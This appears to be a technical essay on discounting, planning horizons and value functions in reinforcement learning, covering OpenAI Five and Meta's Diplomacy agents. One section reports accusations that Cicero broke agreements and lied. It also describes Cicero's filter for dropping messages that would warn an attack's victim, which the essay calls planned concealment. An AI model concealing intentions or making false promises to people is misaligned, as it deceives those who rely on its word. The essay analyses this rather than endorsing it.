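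### How long a horizon is long enough

In the example with the two plans, the discounted choice is also the one that wins most often when the half-life is longer than ten minutes. Every problem with a finite number of situations and actions has such a threshold. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that these problems always have at least one policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal.

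*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that the ranking of policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The proof applies to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in steps, and to policies that make a fixed choice in each situation. For any starting situation, the difference in value between two policies is one polynomial in γ divided by another. Unless the two policies are always equal, this difference is zero for only finitely many values of γ, so their ranking can change only finitely many times. There are also only finitely many such policies to compare, so there is a value of γ below 1 above which none of the rankings change.

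Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal with discounting is also Blackwell-optimal, and therefore has the best possible long-run average reward.

The threshold can be extremely close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) improve the known limits for two-player games in which both players see everything. They cite earlier constructions with random events in which the necessary horizon grows roughly as 2^(n/3) steps for n situations, which is about a billion steps for 90 situations. If nothing is random, all rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in size, and the aim is only the best long-run average, a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is always enough. For 90 situations and W = 1, this is just under six million steps.

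Dota 2 has far more than 90 situations, so these limits don't help in choosing γ for it. A designer has to find a good value by trial, as Ayoub and colleagues did by lowering γ until accuracy in training began to fall.

### Shaped rewards that cannot lengthen the horizon

Potential-based shaping, a well-known way to bring rewards forward, does not change which policy is best, so a short-range strategy that is optimal under discounting remains optimal.

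Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the optimal policy. Their answer uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every situation. The potential might be higher, for example, the closer a robot is to its goal. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

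F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F leaves the optimal policies for that γ unchanged. When the discounted extra rewards are summed over a whole match, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, because the next step starts in s′. If the potential is zero once the match is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting situation. Every policy gets the same total extra reward, so adding it can't change their order.

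Suppose an investment raises the potential by 10 for 20 minutes, after which the potential falls back. The agent immediately gets a bonus of about 10. While the potential stays high, F is slightly negative at every step, because γ × 10 is less than 10. With a half-life of five minutes, these small penalties have a discounted total of about 9.4, and the fall at the end subtracts the other 0.6. Together they cancel the bonus, so the investment still has to return 16 times what the agent put in.

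Potential-based shaping can still make learning much faster. In lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) notes that if Φ equals the true long-run value of each situation, the best achievable value becomes zero everywhere, which is easy to learn. In one experiment from the original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order on a grid. The potential estimated how many steps remained from the number of flags collected. The paper reports that such potentials substantially reduced learning time. They helped the agent find the strategy that was already best under the original rewards.

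Unlike potential-based rewards, which add up to the same total however a match goes, OpenAI Five's shaped rewards gave a larger total to a team that destroyed more towers. They could therefore change which policy was best, and so could lengthen the agent's strategy. An agent with a short horizon had a reason to work towards destroying a tower that would help it win half an hour later, because OpenAI rewarded the destruction itself.

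The 1999 paper also proves that any extra reward not based on a potential can make a worse policy optimal in some problems. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius near the start, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal. With a potential-based reward, it would have lost this gain on the other half of each circle.

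### Getting foresight from a value estimate

An agent can also act on a long horizon without looking far ahead itself, if it has a good estimate of how situations turn out. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a training method. They start with a heuristic h(s), a guess at the long-run value of each situation, and use it to create an easier problem with the following reward and discount factor:

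reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

discount factor: λγ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent has to look. At λ = 1 the agent faces the original problem. At λ = 0 it considers only its next reward and the heuristic's estimate of the value of the situation it reaches. As λ decreases, the agent gives less weight to later rewards and relies more on the heuristic to account for them.

If h is exactly the best achievable long-run value, the optimal policy for the easier problem is also optimal for the original one, whatever λ is. Even an agent that optimises a single step then follows the best long-range strategy, because h already accounts for all later rewards.

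Errors in the estimate add up, however. Suppose h is wrong by at most ε in any situation. An agent that looks one step ahead could overestimate a bad move by nearly ε and underestimate a good one by the same amount, so each decision could cost it almost 2ε. Over a whole horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the total loss is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

With the June 2018 agent's discount factor of 0.9997, this is about 6,700 times ε. Cheng and colleagues give a more general bound that applies for every λ:

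loss ≤ ((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² × ε

With the same γ, the factor in front of ε is about 1,200 at λ = 0.99 and 11 million at λ = 0. The direct count shows that the second number is far too high, but the general bound still shows why an agent that looks further ahead depends less on the heuristic.

These are worst cases, and some errors do no harm. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't affect the agent's choice, which depends only on the differences between estimates. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten positions. A small reward is nearby on the left, while the better route, to the right, starts with a penalty. Halving the discount factor makes the agent go left. If the agent is also given the values of a policy that moves at random, it goes right, even with the shorter horizon. The random policy earns less from the starting position than the short-sighted one, but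 its values increase toward the right. With the short-sighted policy's own values as the heuristic, the agent still goes left.

The method also worked on simulated robots. On a reaching task with little intermediate reward, a standard algorithm struggled even with potential-based shaping, while the version with the heuristic and the shorter horizon learned quickly. On the tasks with frequent rewards, shortening the horizon without a heuristic had no extra benefit.

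A value estimate can lengthen an agent's strategy only if it covers a longer future than the agent's own discounting does. A value function trained with ordinary bootstrapping and the same short discount as the policy doesn't meet this condition. OpenAI Five's value function, for example, discounted distant rewards as heavily as its policy did. An undiscounted prediction of the final score, such as the one in SearchBot, does meet the condition.

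A neural network can play badly even with a perfect estimate. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) explains that the policy still has to learn which action is best in each situation, and this can become more complicated as the horizon grows. In a maze, for example, the right first step towards a distant exit may depend on the entire layout. The paper's remedy is a hierarchical policy, the kind of method OpenAI had expected to need for Dota.

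### Why a shorter horizon can help

Planning over a long horizon takes more effort, and with limited data it can also lead to worse decisions. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate from experience how the world works and then plan with that estimate. It distinguishes the discount factor used to measure success from the one the agent uses for planning.

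Writing both as horizons in steps, H₀ for the one that measures success and H for the one used in planning, their limit on the loss becomes

loss ≤ Rₘₐₓ × ((H₀ − H) + 2H²E)

Here Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward for a step, and E is the sampling error, which falls as the agent collects more data. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and the second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model of the world. The second term grows with the square of the planning horizon.

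Suppose H₀ is 100 steps. If E is 0.01, the sum is lowest at a planning horizon of 25 steps. With a hundred times as much data, E falls to about 0.001, and the full 100 steps is best. (This treats E as independent of the horizon. It actually grows somewhat with H, because a longer horizon increases the number of policies that might be optimal, and with it the chance of picking one that only looks good in the data.)

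Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 small random problems, each with ten situations and two actions. They measured success with a discount factor of 0.99, but agents with little data often did better when they planned with a lower one. The best discount factor for planning rose as the data increased. OpenAI's practice of lengthening the horizon as its agents improved fits this pattern, but OpenAI Five didn't plan with a learned model and could always generate more games, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

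When the model is accurate, the performance lost by planning over a short horizon depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the rewards and of the transitions between states that limit this loss.

Recent work also shows where shortening the horizon stops helping. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a lower discount factor can stabilise learning but isn't feasible for long tasks with rare rewards, such as reaching a distant goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes agents that learned to adjust the settings of a search program. With a horizon of 100 steps, they were competitive on small problems but failed badly on larger ones, where episodes were longer. The researchers suspect that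 performance drops once the horizon is shorter than the episode. OpenAI Five is a counterexample to this as a general rule because its horizon was always shorter than a typical match, although its designers had added rewards along the way.

### Why delay is not the same as difficulty

A reward can come late and still be easy to learn from. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, developed a measure of difficulty that captures this. They imagine an agent that tries every sequence of k actions and then finishes the game at random m times after each sequence. It takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. If there are A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

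k + log_A(m)

for which this procedure is more likely than not to find an optimal policy. (Other researchers use "effective horizon" for 1/(1 − γ), which is a different quantity. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't discount rewards at all.)

Their simplest examples each last T steps. In one, only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. Random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about T, the worst possible. In another, each correct action earns a point immediately, and the effective horizon is close to 1. A third example delays all of those points until the end. The effective horizon hardly changes, because a correct first action raises the average final score even when the rest of the game is played at random.

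Discounting doesn't affect the best policy in this last example either, since all the points arrive at the same time. The delay is the longest possible in the game, but every good action improves the result on its own. The Banshee attack in StarCraft II is closer to the first example, because the early steps bring nothing unless the player completes the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues also calculated exact values for 155 simple game environments. In 104 of them, an agent could play optimally by always choosing the action that gave the best average result if all later actions were random. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon was at most 10.2. PPO solved this task in fewer than 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives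 about 10²⁵ steps.

This may help explain why OpenAI Five could learn so much from self-play. If taking a tower usually helps a team even when both sides play the rest of the match badly, early agents could learn that towers are valuable before they knew how to use the advantage well. But nobody has calculated Dota's effective horizon, and the 155 environments had no random events and lasted at most 200 steps, a hundredth the length of a Dota match.

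### What the training code actually optimises

The calculations above assume that training finds the policy with the best discounted reward, but common training code does something slightly different. Methods such as PPO adjust the policy by estimating a gradient, the direction of change that increases the objective fastest. To maximise the discounted reward from the start of a match, an update should weight an action at step t by γᵗ, as well as discounting the rewards that follow it. Common code omits this weight. With a half-life of five minutes, the weight would give an action half an hour into the match only 1/64 of the influence of an opening move.

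*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed eight well-known algorithms, including PPO, and found that their implementations leave this weight out. Every action counts equally and is judged by the discounted rewards that follow it. Designers usually want this, because an agent that practised mainly its openings would play the rest of the match badly. It also means that the investment rule applies at each decision, with the delay measured from that decision rather than from the start of the match.

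But the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective. Nota and Thomas prove this with an example of only two decisions. They then construct a worse case in which γ is 0 and one adjustable number controls the agent's choice in every situation. An action that is good in the first situation is bad for immediate reward in the second. The update in the second situation is twice as strong and pushes the number the wrong way, so the policy moves towards the lowest possible reward, discounted or undiscounted.

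*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual policy gradient update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted one. On this view, designers want the undiscounted result but discount to make learning manageable. Berner and colleagues similarly describe their goal as the highest probability of beating professional players, although they maximised a discounted, shaped reward.

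How much this matters depends on how freely the policy can vary between situations. If it could set its behaviour separately in each one, each update would still push towards the action with the better discounted future, and the investment rule would hold. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so what it learns in one affects the others. This can do harm, as in the constructed example, but it could also extend a strategy. An agent that learns to take towers late in the match, when the win is close, might also take them early because the situations look similar.

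### When short-horizon training must miss a strategy

Combining the investment rule with milestones gives a single test. Suppose a strategy costs c now, brings smaller rewards r₁, r₂ and so on at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and pays R at time d. Training favours it only if

r₁ × 2^(−t₁/h) + r₂ × 2^(−t₂/h) + … + R × 2^(−d/h) > c

A strategy fails this test if it gives up significant reward now, its payoff comes many half-lives later, and there is no signal of progress in between. That signal could be a shaped reward or an estimate with a longer horizon than the discount. A value function with the same discount doesn't count, because at best it predicts the left-hand side of the inequality.

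Discounting shortens strategy only when all of these conditions hold. If the payoff comes within a half-life or so, a modest gain is enough. If there are rewards on the way, they can make up for most of the reward the strategy gives up, as the tower rewards could for OpenAI Five. If the strategy gives up no reward, the left-hand side only has to be above zero, so even a tiny discounted benefit makes the strategy better, though the benefit may be too small to detect in training.

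OpenAI Five's strategy of giving up its own safe lane to take the enemy's probably doesn't meet the conditions for failure, because it could bring towers and gold within minutes. A better test would be a strategy that gives up gold at a steady rate for 20 minutes, takes no towers and gets its benefit from one decisive fight at the end. With a five-minute half-life, that fight would have to be worth about 5.4 times the total gold given up. If the team gave up the same total at the start, the fight would have to be worth 16 times as much.

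An agent might still play such a strategy because it copied the strategy from human games or carried over a habit from situations in which the payoff came sooner. But if the strategy fails the test, further training would tend to remove it, provided the agent tried the alternative often enough to detect the difference.

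## How far one-turn search reaches: the Diplomacy agents

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Meta (called Facebook until 2021) built SearchBot, DORA, Diplodocus and Cicero, four Diplomacy agents that search only over the current turn. In games against people, three of them scored roughly twice the average share. This might seem surprising, because attacking an ally can gain a supply centre immediately, while keeping the alliance may bring several centres years later in the game. An agent that compares its options one turn at a time might therefore seem likely to betray its allies at every opportunity.

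The Diplomacy agents searched over a single turn, but their objective was the final score. Whether good choices on each turn can add up to a long-range strategy therefore depends mostly on the value function, which has to account for everything that happens after that turn.

### What the agents try to achieve

An outright winner takes the whole score. Games between experienced players often end in a draw, and the researchers usually scored draws by the sum of squares. A player with C centres then gets

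C² / (sum of the squares of all players' centres)

With seven equally good players, the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

Each agent's value function estimates this final score from the board position. Gray and colleagues trained SearchBot's on the results of human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, which started from random networks and learned by self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, whose training began with networks that imitate people and kept it close to human play throughout self-play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which was trained by a similar method and also negotiates with the other players in English.

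| Agent | Value function learned from | Human games used | Lookahead during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | final scores of human games | 46,148 | current turn, then 2 or 3 movement phases played out |
| DORA | self-play from scratch | none | current turn, then 2 movement phases played out in seven-player games |
| Diplodocus | self-play kept close to human play | about 46,000 | current turn |
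| Cicero | self-play kept close to human play, allowing for private agreements | 125,261, of which 40,408 include messages | current turn |

SearchBot's estimate is undiscounted, but DORA and Diplodocus use bootstrapping with a search added. Training moves the value of a position towards

r + γ × (average value of the next positions, given the orders the search predicts)

Neither paper lists a value for γ, but a discount would matter much less here than in Dota 2, because each step is a whole turn. A game that ends in 1908 has 16 movement turns, so even with a γ of 0.99 per movement turn, the result would keep about 85% of its weight at the start. With the final score as the only reward, a discount could affect only how games of different lengths compare.

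### How an agent chooses its orders

A player can have up to 17 units, with an average of 26 valid orders each, so a single turn often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. The agents first reduce these to a short list. For each of the seven players, SearchBot lists the combinations that its imitation policy rates most likely, usually five for every unit the player has.

SearchBot then tries different choices from these lists. The rules determine exactly which board results from everyone's orders, and SearchBot estimates the final scores from that board with its short playout and value function.

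Because all players reveal their orders together, the best orders for each depend on what the others choose. SearchBot deals with this through regret matching, a method that earlier poker programs had used successfully. Every candidate a has a running total R(a), called its regret, which starts at zero. In each round, the program draws one set of orders for every player and updates

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v̄

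Here v(a) is the player's estimated final score if they had chosen candidate a against the orders drawn for the others, and v̄ is the average of these scores over the player's current mix of candidates. In the next round, the player chooses among candidates in proportion to their positive regrets, so orders that would have done better become more common. SearchBot runs 256 to 4,096 rounds, which takes 2 to 20 minutes a turn, and draws its orders from the last mix.

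In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these mixes approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but this convergence is not guaranteed with seven players.

Diplodocus and Cicero also pull their predictions towards human play, using a method called piKL. It assumes that each player maximises

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

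where π is the player's mix of orders, τ is the mix that a policy trained to imitate people would choose, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. If Q(a) is the average estimated score for orders a, the best mix gives a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The method predicts that players will do what people usually do if λ is large, and whatever scores best if λ is small. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ and chooses its own orders with a very small λ. It can therefore predict human habits in the other players and still choose differently when another move is better.

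### An alliance worth keeping

In an invented example, two allies have six centres each. This turn, each can keep the alliance or take a poorly defended centre from the other. The table shows the first player's centres after the turn and the value function's estimate of that player's final score.

| | Ally keeps the alliance | Ally betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps the alliance | 6 centres, 33% | 5 centres, 10% |
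| Player betrays | 7 centres, 21% | 6 centres, 15% |

A player who counted only centres would betray, because this brings one more centre whatever the ally does. The final scores favour a different choice. The 33% represents games that end with ten centres for each ally and eight and six for two other players: 100/(100 + 100 + 64 + 36). The 21% represents games in which the ally retaliates and the first player finishes with eight centres against 11, 9 and 6. If q is the chance that the ally keeps the alliance, the first player should keep it when

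0.33q + 0.10(1 − q) > 0.21q + 0.15(1 − q)

which is true if q is more than about 29%. The agent can reach this decision without searching a second turn, because the value function already reflects what usually follows a betrayal.

The example has two stable outcomes, in which both players keep the alliance or both betray it, because each does best by matching the other's choice. Regret matching could arrive at either. If it starts from an even mix of the two actions, whichever action the first round draws for the ally is the only one with positive regret for the player, so the player chooses that action in the next round.

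The pull towards human play can decide between them. Suppose the first player is equally likely to keep the alliance or break it, and the ally faces the same payoffs. Keeping the alliance is then worth 0.215 to the ally, and breaking it is worth 0.18. If people keep such alliances 80% of the time, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicts that this ally will do so 85% of the time. If people keep them only 20% of the time, the prediction is 26%, which is below the threshold, so the agent attacks first.

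The agent repeats the calculation every turn. As the end of the game approaches, the ally has less time to retaliate, so the estimated value of betrayal rises. On the last turn, the final score depends only on the centres each player holds, so taking a seventh centre raises the agent's score. An agent can therefore keep an alliance for several game years and break it at a good moment without planning the betrayal in advance.

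### What search and the value function each contribute

Searching a single turn made SearchBot much stronger. Its imitation policy scored 20.2% on its own and 51.1% with search against six copies of DipNet, an earlier agent that imitates people. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of an agent. The experts scored 22.5% against the imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot. In 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website, SearchBot scored 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players.

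Playing out more than three or four movement phases before applying the value function brought no further improvement. The value function may already have captured most of what the extra phases would reveal, or the imitation policy may have played them too poorly to add useful information.

SearchBot's value function was learned from human games, so its ability to judge long-term prospects may have come from human players. DORA tests this possibility because it used neither human data nor shaped rewards. Bakhtin and colleagues trained its value function on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, first briefly on final results and then by bootstrapping one turn at a time. DORA played 26 games against five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked one, and scored 87% on average, or 78% after a correction for luck.

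This is good evidence that an agent can learn to play a whole game at a superhuman level from one-turn updates and a reward only at the end. It doesn't show how well the same method would work in Dota 2, where the final reward has to propagate back through some 20,000 steps instead of a few dozen turns.

Even a one-turn search can miss an important reply, which makes the value estimate wrong. In one game, an earlier version of the agent had a French army deep in Austrian territory and rated its position highly. Austria had more than four million valid combinations of orders. Two of them would destroy that army, and the agent considered neither. Human opponents quickly found them. The researchers therefore added a step that makes small local changes to promising orders and checks whether any of them does better. The final version of DORA found the Austrian reply without using this step during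 play.

The results were very different in the seven-player game, where one DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, and one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Two DORA agents from separate training runs also did badly when each played against a group of copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. The researchers think each run settled on its own conventions for cooperating, much like the two stable outcomes in the invented example. A value function that is accurate when an agent plays copies of itself can be very inaccurate for an alliance with a player who follows other conventions.

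Starting from human play helped, but further self-play gradually removed the benefit. One agent that started this way scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000, even though a fixed imitation policy proposed its orders throughout training.

The pull towards human play was meant to prevent this drift. Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was.

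| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat an imitation of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors were three or four percentage points. The researchers therefore don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot.

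Diplodocus's search did no better than an older search method in tests against other agents when it used networks trained only on human games. It did much better with networks trained by human-regularised self-play. All of these agents looked one turn ahead, so the improvement came from better estimates of what happens later and better candidate orders. This fits the theoretical result that a good enough value estimate can replace long lookahead.

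### Whether the turns add up to a campaign

An agent could get high match scores by making good tactical decisions each turn without pursuing any long-term plan. Expert comments are more direct evidence of long-range strategy, although they cover few games. Andrew Goff praised SearchBot's campaign as Germany and rated it 9 out of 10, but he gave a game it played as Italy 3 out of 10. In that game, SearchBot attacked Austria, stopped and then attacked again, while France grew into the leading power. Goff thought some of the tactics were first-rate, but wrote that "Italy requires patience and the AI is showing none at all".

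Three other experts judged seven games by each agent in the Diplodocus tournament, without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that Diplodocus-High took "a longer view of the game" despite its unadventurous tactics. Another praised it for letting weak allies survive even when its units stood next to centres they could easily have taken. The invented example produces the same kind of restraint.

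The first expert liked how Diplodocus-Low cooperated but said it seemed to "reassess alliances every turn" and sometimes abandoned one before gaining anything from it. The third expert found nearly the opposite fault in Diplodocus-High, which often kept proposing its preferred alliance after the other player had refused. The two versions used the same search settings in play, so any real difference in patience must have come from training, where Diplodocus-High was pulled more strongly towards human play. But the experts disagreed widely, perhaps partly because they had seen different games. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak.

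The expert's remark about alliances describes the mechanism accurately. SearchBot and Diplodocus carry no memory from one turn to the next. Each turn, their networks receive the current board, the previous board and the latest orders, and the agents calculate everything again. An alliance lasts only as long as each new calculation favours it. The board position can provide some continuity, because units that have moved away from an ally's border are poorly placed to attack that ally.

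SearchBot's one-turn search was weak in endgames. When one player was about to win unless the others joined forces, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some of these positions, none of its candidate orders could prevent the loss. They also suspected that it had too few endgames to learn from, and that a network given only the board and the latest orders can't predict well how other players will respond to being attacked. They thought that searching more turns ahead might help considerably, but the computation required grows exponentially with depth.

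### How Cicero negotiates

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and nobody told them that one of the participants was an AI. Cicero scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Messages make the choice of orders more complicated, because they change what the other players are likely to do. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe these steps:

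1. Cicero selects 35 candidate sets of orders for each player. It uses one policy that takes account of its conversations and a faster one that doesn't.
2. It pairs itself with each of the other players in turn and runs 256 rounds of piKL to predict that player's orders. The conversation between the two affects the prediction through the human-imitation policy.
3. It combines the six predictions, allowing for the possibility that other players have made private agreements.
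4. It chooses the orders with the best estimated final score, with a small preference for orders that fit its conversations.

In the last step, Cicero only weakly favors the orders a person would be likely to choose after the same conversation. It still chooses orders that a person would be ten times less likely to choose than the alternative if they raise its estimated final score by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

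Cicero's language model then writes messages that fit an "intent", meaning the orders Cicero plans for itself and the orders it is trying to get the recipient to choose. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw and moved its own fleet back. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept fighting.

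Conversation therefore affects the current turn much more than later ones. An intent includes orders up to the next movement turn, but Cicero takes the later orders from a model that imitates people instead of searching for the best ones. Brown and colleagues considered careful planning less important for these orders because the future position is so uncertain.

The value function doesn't receive the messages. If Cicero keeps a promise, the value function can reflect a resulting improvement in its position, but not trust that exists only in the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the course of a game, and that it had little control over other uses of conversation, such as asking questions or revealing information strategically.

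Cicero could discuss long campaigns even though the part of it that chose moves searched only the current turn. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero played Austria. When Italy asked about long-term plans, Cicero recommended the Lepanto, a well-known plan for an Italian attack on Turkey. The researchers describe this as building an alliance by discussing a longer-term strategy. The advice probably came from Cicero's language model, which had learned from almost 13 million human messages what Austrian players suggest to Italy. It may have been good advice, but it isn't evidence that Cicero had planned the campaign.

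### Whether Cicero's betrayals were premeditated

The difference between a pattern and a plan is central to a dispute about Cicero's honesty. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, accuses Cicero of premeditated deception, broken agreements and outright lies. They argue that Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, attacked Russia despite an agreement, and led a human player to believe it had a girlfriend.

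Meta's researchers describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained the language model to write messages that match a player's intended orders. To infer the intended orders, they used data that excluded the 5% of turns most likely to involve lies. During play, Cicero based its messages on the orders it planned to give that turn.

This design allows Cicero to break a promise that was honest when made. It might promise support, receive a message from another player, recalculate and attack instead. Apart from a small preference for orders that fit the conversation, nothing in the system binds Cicero to its earlier promises. The player it attacks can't tell whether Cicero changed its plan after the promise or had intended to attack all along.

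Cicero could also make a false promise by mistake. Experts judged messages from its language model in 126 situations, before any filtering, and found that 93% were consistent with its plan. In a small test, a filter for messages that contradicted the intended orders caught 65% of them. So some messages must have promised one thing while Cicero was planning another.

Another filter provides the strongest support for Park and colleagues. Cicero's developers worried that it might tell its victims about an attack, so they had it estimate how each possible message would affect the success of its intended orders and discard messages that lowered its expected score. While planning an attack, Cicero could therefore choose what to tell the victim based on what would help the attack succeed. This is planned concealment, at least within a turn, although the filter would more naturally favour silence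 or a change of subject than a false promise.

A betrayal planned over several turns fits Cicero's design less well. Cicero neither stored nor searched for a plan to befriend a player now and attack three years later. Its value function may have favoured positions from which a later attack would be profitable, as in the invented example, but that is different from making a promise in order to break it.

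The most direct evidence of whether Cicero's attack was premeditated would be the orders it intended when it made the promise. If those orders already included the attack, the deception was at least not due to a later change of plan. If the attack was added only after a later message, it wasn't premeditated. The published conversations and moves can't distinguish these cases on their own.

The girlfriend claim is a different sort of falsehood, because Cicero planned only orders on the board and could not have invented a relationship as part of a strategy. The language model probably produced the sort of thing people write in online chats. Park and colleagues may be right that the claim made Cicero more convincing as a human player, but that doesn't show that Cicero intended this effect.

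### Later assessments and language models without game training

Cicero's results showed that it could win, but not how well it negotiated. *Science*, which published the work, had described Cicero as mastering Diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) disputes this, arguing that mastery also requires persuasion, deception and cooperation. The paper reports new games between Cicero and people, who were asked to mark messages they thought were lies and opponents they thought were AIs. This tests negotiation better than the league score, which also reflects Cicero's strong moves.

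A value function can also help detect deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) flags proposals that are likely to be deceptive, using a model from Cicero that estimates rewards. A player can thus spot suspicious offers with the same estimates that an agent uses to judge when a betrayal would benefit it.

More recent agents rely on general language models for much of the strategic knowledge that Meta's agents learned from Diplomacy games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language models play the full game, including negotiation, without specialised training. They repeatedly revised the text that describes the board until a 24-billion-parameter model could complete matches reliably. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately.

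These models have no value function trained on Diplomacy. If they keep an alliance for several years, they must be relying on general knowledge, reasoning during the game, or both. Their training text probably included discussions of Diplomacy strategy, so keeping such an alliance would not show that they had discovered long-range strategy themselves. Completing a match is also a much weaker achievement than Cicero's league results.

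Training on the game still seems to help, and it may need much less data than before. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, so it doesn't have to compare huge numbers of complete combinations of orders. The model outperformed Cicero with 1.5% of the data Cicero required. It was trained toward an equilibrium strategy for the game, so it didn't have to learn its strategy from general text alone.

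## Whether the agents plan ahead or only react well

Berner and colleagues asked whether OpenAI Five plans its attacks on towers or only takes the best target within reach, and replays rarely settle the question. A hero that walks past an easy target on the way to a tower looks like it is planning, but a network can learn in training that walking towards towers leads to more reward without ever forming a plan. Evidence from inside the network is more informative. If an agent has a plan, its network should contain information about the attack that a spectator couldn't guess from the map. If researchers change that information but not the game, the heroes should go somewhere else. Extra computation before acting should also help an agent that plans, but do little for one that only reacts.

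### Reading OpenAI Five's memory

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for evidence of planning in the memory state that the network carries from step to step. They reasoned that the agent had few other ways to keep its actions consistent over long stretches of play. They trained small extra networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from this memory. These events included which enemy buildings a hero would help destroy, which buildings its team would lose, which parts of the map the hero would reach, and the hero's future kills, deaths and gold.

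The decoders learned from the same 34-second slices of play as the agent, so Raiman and colleagues used bootstrapping to teach them about later events. Let xₜ be 1 if the event happens at step t and 0 otherwise. The correct answer for that step is then

yₜ = the larger of xₜ and γyₜ₊₁

At the end of a slice, the decoder's own prediction stands in for the missing later answer. For gold, kills and deaths, the rule adds up the discounted amounts instead of taking the larger number. The decoders had their own discount factor, 1 − 1/900, which halves the answer for about every 83 seconds of delay before the event. For a tower that is certain to fall in 90 seconds, the correct answer is 0.47.

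Raiman and colleagues used 4,000 games to choose a threshold that turns these numbers into yes-or-no predictions, then tested the decoders on 1,000 other self-play games. They used memory states from different points in the agent's training, up to version 56,000. Predictions of the team's own attacks peaked by version 10,000, while predictions of enemy attacks kept improving to the end. The decoders could also predict attacks earlier when the agent had trained longer. Raiman and colleagues concluded that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

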